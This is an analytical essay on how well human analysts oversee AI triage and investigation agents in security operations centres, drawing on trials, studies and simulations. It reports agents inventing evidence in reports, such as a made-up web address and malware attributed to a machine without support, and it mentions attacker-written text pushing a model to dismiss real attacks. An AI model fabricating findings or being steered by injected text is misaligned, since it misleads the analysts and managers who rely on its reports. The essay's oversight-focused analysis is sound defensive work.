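The top row also weakens the claim about flagged emails. Analysts who check them remove nine of the agent's 20 false alarms but wrongly dismiss ten of the 80 attacks it correctly flagged. A missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so these checks do more harm than good. Bono's rule therefore has people review the emails where they lose attacks, instead of those where they would catch some. A SOC could improve the result by requiring a second opinion before anyone dismisses a flagged email.

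### When the review is worth its cost

Reading the 900 cleared emails with the verdicts shown takes about 27 hours and catches 11 attacks, or about two and a half hours per attack. With the verdicts hidden, it takes about 36 hours and catches 17, or a little over two hours per attack. Hiding the verdicts also leads to many more false alarms. If each false alarm takes more than about three minutes to clear up, showing the verdicts takes less time per attack caught, though it catches fewer attacks.

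Two and a half hours of review is probably worthwhile, because recovering from an intrusion takes far longer. A reported phishing email has already made one employee suspicious, so the danger comes mainly from colleagues who received the same message, or from an employee who clicked before reporting it. Many missed emails will do no harm, but one like these may be how the hospital's attacker got the payroll clerk's password.

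The answer also depends on what else the analysts could do with the time. Bono notes that large companies can receive thousands of reports a week. At 1,000 a week, the review would take most of one analyst's working week, and that time might be better spent on alerts about administrator accounts. At a hospital with 100 reports a week, the review would take less than three hours.

A better agent makes the review harder to justify. If the agent missed 3% of attacks instead of 20%, the 900 cleared emails would contain about three attacks, and reviewers would spend around 16 hours for each one they caught. The hospital would then do better to review a sample, plus any email sent to people who can move money or change accounts, than to read all 900.

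These calculations probably overstate how well reviewers would do. In the trial, one email in five was an attack, whereas in the cleared pile it would be about one in 45, and people who rarely find anything may stop looking hard. Hiding the verdict is also difficult in practice, because an analyst who knows that a pile contains only cleared emails knows the verdict on each one. To hide it, the hospital would have to mix cleared and flagged emails in random order, so analysts could no longer deal with the most dangerous first.

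Bono's conclusion may therefore be right for a busy SOC with an accurate agent, but it does not follow for every SOC or for other kinds of alert. Microsoft's documentation describes a preview version that also closes cloud and identity alerts it judges to be false, including alerts about password guessing and possible tampering with logs. The documentation cites the phishing agent's results in support. The trial did not measure how often the agent misses such attacks or how often reviewers would catch those misses, which could be much more harmful than missing a phishing email.

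### Smaller experiments on advice in security decisions

Two other experiments from 2025, both small, tested people who could question a model as well as read its verdict. The participants were not professional analysts.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to judge six emails for phishing and 24 people to judge four records of network traffic. Everyone did half of the task alone and half with a model that answered their questions. The phishing group used Llama2-7B and the traffic group used GPT-4, both now very old.

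| Task | Measure | Model alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing | Recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion | Precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion | Recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

In both tasks, people and the model together had a higher F1 than either alone, unlike in Microsoft's trial, possibly because people and the model made different mistakes. The traffic model missed half of the intrusions but raised no false alarms, so a person could improve the result by catching some of those it missed. Participants could also ask about a particular link or network port, which gave them information to make their own judgement.

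The evidence for this is thin, though. Each person judged only three emails or two traffic records with the model's help. In the traffic task, everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

Tariq and colleagues also counted how advice affected participants' answers. Participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 28 cases, gave up a correct answer after bad advice in eight, and ignored good advice and stayed wrong in 14. The advice did more good than harm, but confident wording swayed people whether or not the advice was correct. In the phishing task, the odds that participants followed the model's advice were nearly five times higher when it sounded definite.

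Triage agents attach written explanations to their verdicts. An explanation such as "no evidence of phishing was found" sounds equally certain whether the agent searched thoroughly or poorly.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 21 master's students, of whom eleven worked unaided and ten could use any language model. The students with a model did better on the easy and medium tasks. The largest difference was on a legitimate message, which 88% of the students with a model recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided students. Microsoft's analysts showed the same pattern. People looking for phishing suspect too many messages, and a model's advice reassures them, sometimes wrongly.

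Results on the hard tasks were mixed. One question asked students to match defensive strategies to threats. Every student with a model matched redundancy (spare systems and copies) to ransomware, while the unaided students spread their answers across all four threats. Such agreement is useful when the model is right, but a second analyst who consults the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes, so the hospital should not count that analyst as an independent check.

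Pekaric and colleagues also found that students who scored higher on a questionnaire about recovering from stress did better with a model. The correlation was strong (0.86), but it came from ten people with very similar questionnaire scores. A larger study would be needed before using the questionnaire to choose analysts.

### Why people let wrong suggestions through

A much larger experiment helps to explain why reviewers accept mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly from an AI system, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors.

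Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. An even trade like that would not help a SOC. Most triage systems create the same imbalance of effort, because agreeing that an alert is harmless takes one click, while disagreeing starts an investigation. The hospital could even out the effort by asking the analyst to name the evidence for closing an alert, or by letting them pass a doubtful one to a colleague with one click.

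Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only 75 pence. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about it a week earlier, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures.

Whether workers caught an error depended most on its kind. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A reviewer will probably do well at checking whether an agent copied a network address correctly. Noticing that the agent searched the wrong machine is closer to the third kind, and missing that mistake can result in closing an alert about a real attack.

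### Experience, training and warnings

Evidence from medicine suggests that using experienced reviewers and training them is not a sufficient remedy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

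The initial run of correct suggestions may have made the effect worse by winning the readers' trust. An agent that has closed alerts correctly for months would win trust in the same way. Beck and colleagues did not find that early correct suggestions made the effect worse, but they varied only the first three suggestions, and their workers had not built up respect for the equipment over a career.

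Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a model. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice had none, so the trained doctors did not fully make up for bad advice. Because no group worked without the model, part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice, and the trial does not show how far bad advice lowered scores below the doctors' unaided level.

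General warnings about accuracy also seem weak. Microsoft's Aware analysts knew that one "harmless" verdict in 20 was wrong, and nearly half still missed the attack. Reviewers who get such a warning know there is a mistake but not which verdict it is in.

### Pointing reviewers to the doubtful cases

Case-specific warnings look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a score with a red, amber or green light. The score averaged ratings from three models, each from a different family. Doctors who had these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

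The trial tested both aids together, so it is unclear which one helped. Microsoft's result suggests the light did, since general accuracy figures had so little effect in Microsoft's trial. A SOC could do something similar by having different models judge each closure and showing analysts where they disagree. But a green light on a missed attack would probably make a reviewer even less likely to check it.

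*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether correct or incorrect. Links to sources and visible contradictions within an explanation reduced reliance on incorrect answers. In radiology, by contrast, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only its answer.

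*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and offers a way to reconcile such results: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the image, but an analyst who reads that an email "aligns with legitimate marketing practices" has nothing comparable to check. The agent should instead give the analyst a report that links to the log entries it used and lists the searches that returned nothing.

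Showing an agent's uncertainty can also help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which showing uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice or made them rely on it less. But an agent's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

### Making reviewers think first

Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept an answer. In the simplest version, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and the review in *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. The Control group's result in Microsoft's trial gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If analysts judged each email first and kept to their suspicions, they would miss about 17% of the wrongly cleared attacks instead of 46%. However, they would probably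 drop some of those suspicions after seeing the verdict.

*Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and links the method to alert fatigue among doctors. If a SOC asks analysts for a written judgement on each of 900 emails, they will probably start typing the same few words.

Asking reviewers a narrower question may work better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plan and draft for a writing task. Participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, consider what would happen if a step changed, do both, or do neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse.

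Participants still thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a SOC that chooses between such prompts by its analysts' preference could pick the weaker one. For a closed alert, the equivalent question would be what the agent assumed, for example that the clerk was travelling when the account logged in from abroad.

### Testing the reviewers

Nobody has yet shown how well most of these remedies work in a SOC. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a way to display an agent's confidence and describes a test with 40 participants, but leaves it to future work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports that analysts in a university SOC catch some of an agent's mistakes in daily work, but nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing how many mistakes the analysts missed.

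A SOC can measure that rate itself by planting mistakes, as Bono did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions "reliance drills", which test whether an organisation's staff depend too much on an AI system. It also lists making people more accountable for their decisions, a measure from research on older kinds of automation.

For the hospital, a drill could mean adding 30 old phishing emails to the review queue over a few months, each with a false "harmless" verdict. If analysts catch 25 of them, the review is worth keeping. If they catch only three, the hospital should change how the review works or spend the analysts' time elsewhere.

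The drills should include some emails without the agent's verdict, because analysts' skill at judging emails unaided may fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after three months of working with it. Analysts who see only the emails that an agent has flagged get no practice with the rest, so the hospital cannot assume that they could take over the queue if the agent failed.

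## Investigating and writing up incidents: Google's analysts and a university SOC

Microsoft's analysts had to accept or reject a verdict on a single email. An analyst reviewing a report on a whole investigation has more to check, because the report may contain dozens of statements, any of which can be wrong. The hospital's report on the payroll clerk's account will go to managers, auditors and lawyers who never open the logs. If it wrongly states that the intruder copied no staff records, the hospital may fail to warn the people affected.

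SOC staff seem more willing to let language models write up incidents than investigate them. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners, who valued the models for automating reports but rated incident analysis as not yet feasible. The two tasks are hard to separate, because summarising an investigation requires judging what happened and which facts matter.

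### Google's summaries, with and without a model

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write the summary that closes an incident at Google. They used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusion, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the record of each investigation without the analyst's final summary, and the model wrote its own in two or three sentences.

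The study involved 18 Google security analysts, most with more than ten years' experience. Fifteen of them read incident records and chose between the model's summary and the original human-written one, labelled only A and B. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the model's in the other 83. They chose the human summary in 33 of 42 comparisons for malware, but were almost evenly split on phishing and cryptocurrency mining.

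| Reason the analysts gave | Against the model's summary | In favour of the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 35% | 41% |
| Factual accuracy | 42% | 4% |
| Conciseness | 17% | 11% |
| Readability | 2% | 14% |

Both the model's summaries and the human ones left out details. Analysts found important details missing from the model's summary in 35% of comparisons, but in 41% they credited it with relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked. Factual errors were the main difference between the model's summaries and the human ones. About four analysts judged each incident, so the 42% could count one bad summary several times and is not the share of summaries that contained an error.

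Some of the errors were minor, such as giving an incident's codename as the name of the malware. Others could have misled a manager. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, although its first stage had run. Another said that a project's owner was working to improve security, although nobody had recorded this. A third left out that investigators had found no sign that anyone had used an exposed key.

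An earlier test at the company had the opposite result. Google (2024) reported that its security teams rated 50 model-written summaries 10% higher than 50 human ones, and that drafting with the model took 51% less time. The results may differ because Kramer and colleagues had analysts read the incident record first, a step that Google's account of the earlier test doesn't mention. Someone who reads only the summary can appreciate its clear prose without being able to spot an invented fact. This explanation is only a guess, since the prompts and incidents also differed. Google still required a person to review every draft, and it stopped using the model on very short records after the model made up most of the summary in such cases.

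### Summaries that a person edited

Kramer and colleagues also had analysts write some summaries from scratch and others by editing the model's draft. Of 75 drafts, 44 needed at least some factual correction. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

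Two other analysts then compared the edited summaries with the originals. They preferred the edited version in 116 of 150 judgements (77%), preferred the original in 17 and saw no difference in the other 17.

This result supports human-machine teaming less strongly than it appears to. The researchers acknowledge that analysts wrote the originals during real incidents, perhaps in a hurry. Analysts in the experiment also wrote 67 summaries from scratch under the same conditions, which would have made a fairer comparison, but the final evaluation did not use them. The 77% may therefore partly reflect a second, calmer look at the incident. The edited summaries were also about 30% longer than the originals, which left more room for detail.

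The study does not report how many errors remained after editing, so it does not show whether the person's check worked. The hospital's lawyers would care more about the remaining errors than about which version read better.

Of the 13 analysts who completed a survey, seven preferred to start from a draft and five preferred to work alone. The main complaint was the effort of checking facts. One analyst said that when the model made things up, editing took longer than writing from scratch.

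Another analyst objected to automating the summary because writing it forced them to step back and check that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed up every lead. A SOC that automates the summary could therefore lose this check, even if the drafts were perfect.

### Do newer models still invent things?

The Google experiments ran from July to December 2024 with a model that is now very old. A newer test on a different kind of report suggests that models have become good at including the key facts but still add claims not found in the evidence. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models write reports on evidence from two phones, then checked each claim.

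For the first phone, all three models reported all 27 key facts, but the evidence contradicted or did not adequately support 23% of their claims. That share ranged from 13% for Qwen3-235B to 39% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the second phone, the researchers had judged that the evidence justified no findings, but the models made 48 factual claims about it, and the evidence supported only eight of them.

References to the evidence did not guarantee that claims were correct either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave valid references for 168 of the 189 claims that needed one, while Llama gave none for 135. An analyst who sees a reference after every sentence may assume somebody has checked it.

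These are small, cheap or old models, so the best current ones may do better. People also find it difficult to judge whether a claim is supported. The three researchers who labelled the 612 claims initially disagreed on 118 of them.

The choice of model matters a great deal in investigation. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, gave eight models 17 malware cases. An ordinary program first searched the logs and condensed the results, and the models then answered questions such as which computer was infected. Claude Sonnet 4 found 94% of the known answers on average and GPT-5-mini 64%. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.2 found 68% and the much older Llama 3.1 70B 81%.

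In a staged intrusion, every attack step the models reported was real, and the two best models found 25 of the 26 steps. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had developed the log searches for the attacks in the test. An unfamiliar attack might leave traces that all the searches miss.

Checking a draft automatically can remove some unsupported claims. In *DeepFaith*, Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026) compared each statement with the evidence and regenerated reports that scored too low. Together with stricter prompting, this cut the share of unsupported claims from 32% to 8%. But the evidence included other models' estimates of what the attacker was doing, so a report could match it and still be wrong about the attack.

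### An agent that could only read

Vendors now sell agents that carry out whole investigations. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* describes a Google agent that gathers evidence, gives a verdict and explains it, while analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions".

*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, published in September 2026, describes an agent with narrower powers at a large university. During the 14-month study, two doctoral students worked as analysts in the university's SOC and built the agent around the work they saw there. They offered it to experienced colleagues for the last four months, and six used it on the 108 tickets in the analysis (a ticket records an alert and how it was handled).

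In a typical investigation, the agent checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the logs for the university computer that contacted it, and looks up the computer's owner. It then drafts a report. The analyst can question the agent, ask it for more work or edit the draft before filing the report and closing the ticket.

The agent's tools could only retrieve information. It could not disable an account, change a system or close a ticket, so a bad run wasted an investigation but left the network unchanged. Restricting the tools is a stronger safeguard than telling an agent to be careful, because the restriction holds even when the model makes a bad decision. It does not prevent harm that results from a person acting on the agent's mistakes. For example, an analyst may agree with the agent that an intrusion is harmless and leave the intruder in the network.

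### What the analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts reused at least part of the agent's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%). They kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%, so the high rate of reuse shows that they found the drafts useful, but not that they trusted the agent's judgement. In 34 reports, they removed the action it had proposed and recommended no action.

The table shows how the verdicts changed. Its counts follow from the study's published figures.

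| Agent's verdict | Closed as harmless | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Many of the changes drew on knowledge the agent lacked. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless, 15 came from a rule that flags the use of a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Analysts knew that students often set this up on their own devices, but the agent's tools did not provide that information. This is a good reason to leave the verdict to a person.

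Analysts also deleted the agent's stated doubts from 26 reports they closed as harmless. They may have been right to overrule it, but an auditor reading such a report later cannot see that the evidence was ambiguous. The hospital should keep the doubts in the report and have the analyst add what settled them.

The first row of the table shows that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts. These may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated them. In Microsoft's trial, analysts often failed to catch false "harmless" verdicts. The university study therefore provides good evidence that analysts correct an agent that is too suspicious, but almost no evidence that they catch attacks the agent misses.

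### How much time did it save?

Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets. One said the agent saved half the usual time, another said about 40%, and the third said ten minutes a ticket. The researchers estimate from these answers and the recorded times that the agent saved 30% to 50% of the time.

| Analyst | Median time with the agent | Own estimate of the time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
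| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex |

The figures for analysts A2 and A3 fit the estimate. A5 saved time only if most of their tickets were complex. The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate how long the work took, but nobody timed the same analysts without the agent. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent and may have picked the ones it handled well.

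The study covers a single university where most of the analysts are students, and only experienced analysts got access to the agent. It was not an official tool, and analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers suggest this encouraged caution and wonder whether trust would change if managers approved the agent. By the last two weeks, one analyst, A2, was already saying, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

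### Seven disagreements and one clear error

In seven cases, the agent called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. The researchers regard six of these as judgement calls, though they also built the agent. Four concerned incoming traffic that matched an attack-detection rule but came from large cloud providers' addresses with clean reputations, and the firewall had already blocked it. The agent seems to have been judging whether somebody had attempted an attack, and the analyst whether anyone still needed to act. A SOC could avoid some of these disputes by asking the two questions separately.

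The seventh was a clear error by the agent:

1. A Windows computer contacted a legitimate website that tells visitors their own internet address.
2. This set off an alert, because some data-stealing malware uses such sites to report a victim's address.
3. As background, the alert linked to a page about one such program. The page identified the program by its hash, a code calculated from a file's contents.
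4. The agent looked up the hash, although nothing connected it to this computer.
5. Its draft said that the computer's records showed no matching activity.
6. The same draft named the malware, described it as though it were on the computer, and gave a "malicious" verdict.

The malware and its hash were real. The mistake was to treat an example from the alert's documentation as evidence about the computer under investigation. A manager at the hospital who trusted such a report might wipe a healthy machine or tell staff that someone had stolen their passwords.

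On another ticket, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The address looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered that the agent had made it up only by asking where it had come from. When the agent misused a tool, by contrast, the tool returned a visible error.

The researchers recorded only this one fabrication in 108 tickets, but that count is not directly comparable with the 23% in the phone reports. Das and colleagues counted every claim that lacked enough support, while the university study counted evidence that no tool had returned. The malware report would be an error under the first definition but not necessarily under the second, because the hash and the page about it both existed.

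### Why ease of checking mattered

At first, the agent reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts did not want to rely on it, and one repeated every search by hand. The analysts used the agent on only three tickets in more than four weeks.

The researchers then changed the tools to take a screenshot of each page the agent consulted. Screenshots show where a result came from, which is why analysts had always put them in their own reports. The model could describe a search that never happened, but it had no way to produce an image, so an analyst could now confirm a result at a glance. The agent's share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four.

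The researchers conclude that analysts need more than accuracy to adopt an agent. The agent's investigations had stayed essentially the same, but analysts could check them much more quickly. If checking a report takes as long as doing the investigation, the analyst saves time only by skipping the check.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar from six months in a multinational company's SOC. Analysts treated the model's output, including drafts on the causes of incidents, as provisional. They asked how quickly they could inspect it, whether it was consistent, and whether checking it cancelled out the time saved. The two studies share some researchers, so this is not fully independent support.

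The explanation is convincing, but more changed than the screenshots. Analysts also began to write their own instructions for the agent, and the researchers introduced a new report layout in July. When an analyst had written the instructions, the final report typically kept 98% of the draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. Use may have increased partly because the reports suited the analysts better.

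Greater use also does not mean better oversight. A screenshot proves what a page says, but not that the page has anything to do with the computer under investigation. In the malware case, a genuine screenshot of the page about the hash would have made the wrong report look better supported. A reviewer needs to see where each piece of evidence came from and what connects it to the conclusion.

Having another model check these connections may not help. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026), two small models reviewed 24 files of network evidence with planted defects, such as outdated data or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both models accepted all 24 files, while a simple program rejected them all and accepted the six files without defects. The researchers had written the program to find exactly those defects, which gave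 it an advantage.

A SOC can do the same for mistakes it has already seen. For the malware error, a program could check whether the hash appears in any record from the computer and flag the sentence if it does not. The analyst could then concentrate on statements that no simple rule can settle. For example, if the hospital's draft says the intruder copied no staff records, the analyst should check whether the logs cover the whole night and would have shown any copying.

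## Containing an attack: automatic action compared with human review

Errors in an incident report can usually be corrected later, but containment often cannot wait, because the attacker keeps working while the defenders decide. If an attacker is using the payroll clerk's account to copy staff records at two in the morning, disabling the account at nine will not undo the copying. The objection that human approval is too slow is therefore strong here, though it was weak for plans checked months ahead.

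### The case for acting before anyone approves

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time from entering one system to moving to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average for criminal intruders fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. One attacker began taking data four minutes after getting in, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026).

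AFCEA's *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize-winning essay by the technology journalist David Geer, argues that approval queues cannot keep up with fast attacks. In Geer's example, an attacker uses an AI tool to find a flaw in a cloud service and starts moving through a company's network within seconds. The defensive system detects the intrusion but has to wait for an overworked analyst, who takes 20 minutes to deal with the alert, and by then the attacker has the data.

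Geer proposes keeping a person "on the loop": the commander would set goals in advance, let the agent isolate machines by itself, and review its actions afterwards. Geer also argues that attackers can now produce thousands of variants of an attack for pennies, while each defensive action that needs approval takes an expensive analyst's time.

Geer gives no source for the 20 minutes, though it seems realistic for a busy SOC. The advance order is the weaker part of the proposal. In the example, the agent must keep core services running 99.9% of the time and immediately isolate any machine that shows unauthorised movement. The uptime target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the suspicious machine is the payroll server, the agent can isolate it for only that long before missing the target, and it has no instructions on which requirement takes priority.

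### Who makes this argument

Many of the people who argue for autonomous response on grounds of speed also sell it. Aubley, chief executive of Sevii, which sells such a system, argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026) that autonomous AI lets defenders find and fix threats at machine speed. In a column for SC Media, Aubley calls for a response "without a human in the loop". BMW i Ventures, an investor in Sevii, makes the same case in *Why We Backed Sevii and the Case for Autonomous Cyber Remediation* (2026). Yet SecurityWeek reports that Sevii's product can either act autonomously or let a human defender trigger the response.

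CrowdStrike publishes figures on how fast attackers move, and it also sells defences against them. Wiz's *AI Threat Readiness Pillar 4* calls for containment that "doesn't wait for a human to start the clock", and Wiz offers automated containment. Google Cloud advertises software that autonomously contains active attacks across a customer's whole environment.

Attackers who use agents probably will get faster, so the vendors' argument may be right despite their commercial interest. But speed is easy to advertise, and buyers also need to know how often a product isolates healthy systems and how often it misses an attack. Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, is "extremely skeptical" of the sales pitches and warns against confusing automation with safety.

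### A simulation of 73 attacks

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, directly compared automatic containment with human review in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The attacks included stolen accounts, unverified programs, insiders who abused their access and data theft. Harmless events that resemble attacks, such as engineers' emergency repairs, happened alongside them.

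Detection software raised 114 alerts in a day and a half, and a language model judged each one malicious, harmless or in need of review. Canale then simulated the response under different policies. Under one, a person reviewed every alert. Under the automatic policy, the system isolated the account or machine at once if the model judged the alert malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the model judged it harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

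| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions per day | None | 16, of which 2 were wrongful |

Canale also tried a stricter automatic policy that required 95% confidence before isolating anything. It took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. Over the whole run, that works out at 21 isolations with two mistakes, compared with 24 isolations and three mistakes under the looser policy. The stricter policy therefore made one fewer wrongful isolation and two fewer correct ones. Canale does not report how many attacks it contained.

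The models' stated confidence was again a poor guide to whether they were right. The Brier score, a common measure of how accurate probability estimates are, is 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50%. The two commercial models in the study scored 0.25 and 0.18.

### Why the faster policy contained fewer attacks

Only 39 of the 73 attacks raised an alert, so no policy could have contained the other 34. Human review contained 32 of the 39. The automatic policy contained only 17, mainly because the model had closed alerts about real attacks before anyone could act on them.

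Canale does not name the model used in this part of the study, but the number of alerts the model passed on matches the number for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the smaller of the two commercial models. Elsewhere in the study, Flash-Lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks. The automatic policy contained 17 of the remaining 22.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
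| Attacks that raised an alert | 39 | 39 |
| Attacks with an alert still open | 39 | 22 |
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |

These were errors of judgement rather than hallucinations or run-to-run variation. Flash-Lite never cited an event that was missing from its evidence, and it gave the same verdict on every alert when Canale repeated the run. In a separate test, text written by an attacker made the model close even more alerts about real attacks.

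A stronger model would have narrowed the gap between the automatic policy and human review but not eliminated it. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, so the automatic policy could have contained at most 27, compared with the 32 that human review contained.

The median times also make the automatic policy look better than it was, because they cover only the attacks that each policy contained, and the automatic policy contained fewer than half of the 39 detected attacks.

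The automatic policy was fast because the model could isolate suspects without waiting, but it missed attacks because the model could also close alerts. A SOC could let the model isolate suspects but not close alerts. On Canale's figures, the model would still make its 16 isolations a day without waiting, and people would review the other 60 alerts, including those about the 17 attacks that the model had dismissed. Canale did not test this policy, but it would probably combine most of the speed with most of the 32 containments.

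It would not save much work, since people would still review 60 alerts a day. The need for speed is a reason to let an agent isolate machines, but only the shortage of analysts is a reason to let it close alerts, though advocates of automation tend to present the two as one argument. Canale's results show how harmful letting an agent close alerts can be.

The simulation also somewhat understates what automation can do. Canale later built a better system, in which fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it is highly confident. On the same 73 attacks, that system with Gemini 4 kept 49 visible to analysts, partly because it detected more of them. Canale did not repeat the containment test with this system, so 17 should not be taken as the best an automatic policy could do.

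### How accurate was the simulated reviewer?

Canale gives the simulated reviewer a delay, drawn from a distribution for working hours, but no error rate. The reviewer therefore seems to judge every alert correctly, and real analysts would do worse. Timing probably explains why seven detected attacks went uncontained.

Unaided analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial recognised 79% of attacks. As a rough estimate, Canale's reviewers would have contained about 25 attacks at that rate instead of 32, which is still more than the automatic policy's 17. Human review would lose its lead only if reviewers missed nearly half of the attacks they saw.

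Human reviewers could take more wrongful actions than the agent. Unaided analysts in the phishing trial mistook 35% of harmless emails for attacks. Canale's reviewers would have seen about 33 false alarms a day, and at the same error rate they would have isolated 11 or 12 healthy accounts or machines a day, compared with two for the agent. The real figure may be much lower, because analysts probably think harder before isolating a server than before labelling an email. But Canale reports wrongful actions only for the automatic policies, so the study cannot show that human review does less damage to healthy systems.

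The reviewer's delay is uncertain too. A hospital with nobody on duty at night could wait far longer than 28.7 minutes for a review, and the clerk's intruder arrived at two in the morning. As far as the paper describes, the delay also did not depend on how serious an alert was. A real SOC can review an alert about the payroll server first, which would shorten the delay for the most serious alerts.

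### When 20 minutes matter

The automatic policy could still be better if late containment is worth much less than early containment. Suppose that containing an attack after 28.7 minutes is worth a fraction *f* of containing it after 8.9 minutes. The 32 slower containments are then worth less than the 17 faster ones if

32*f* < 17

which means that *f* must be below about 53%. The wait of about 20 minutes has to destroy almost half of the benefit.

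The value of *f* depends on the attack. If ransomware spreads over several hours, containing it after half an hour still saves most of the network, and *f* is close to 1. If a thief needs 15 minutes to copy the staff records, they would finish before containment under human review but not under automatic containment, so *f* is close to 0. A thief who starts copying four minutes into the attack and finishes by the eighth minute is done before containment under either policy. Automatic containment has its greatest advantage against attacks that do most of their damage between about nine and 29 minutes after they begin.

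The 8.9 minutes also show that approval is not the only source of delay. The model took about a second per alert and isolation was immediate, so most of that time passed before the model received anything. In another of Canale's experiments, the median time to detect an attack rose from three seconds to almost 39 minutes when the software released alerts every hour instead of immediately. A SOC that collects its logs in hourly batches would save more time by collecting them more often than by removing the person who approves the response.

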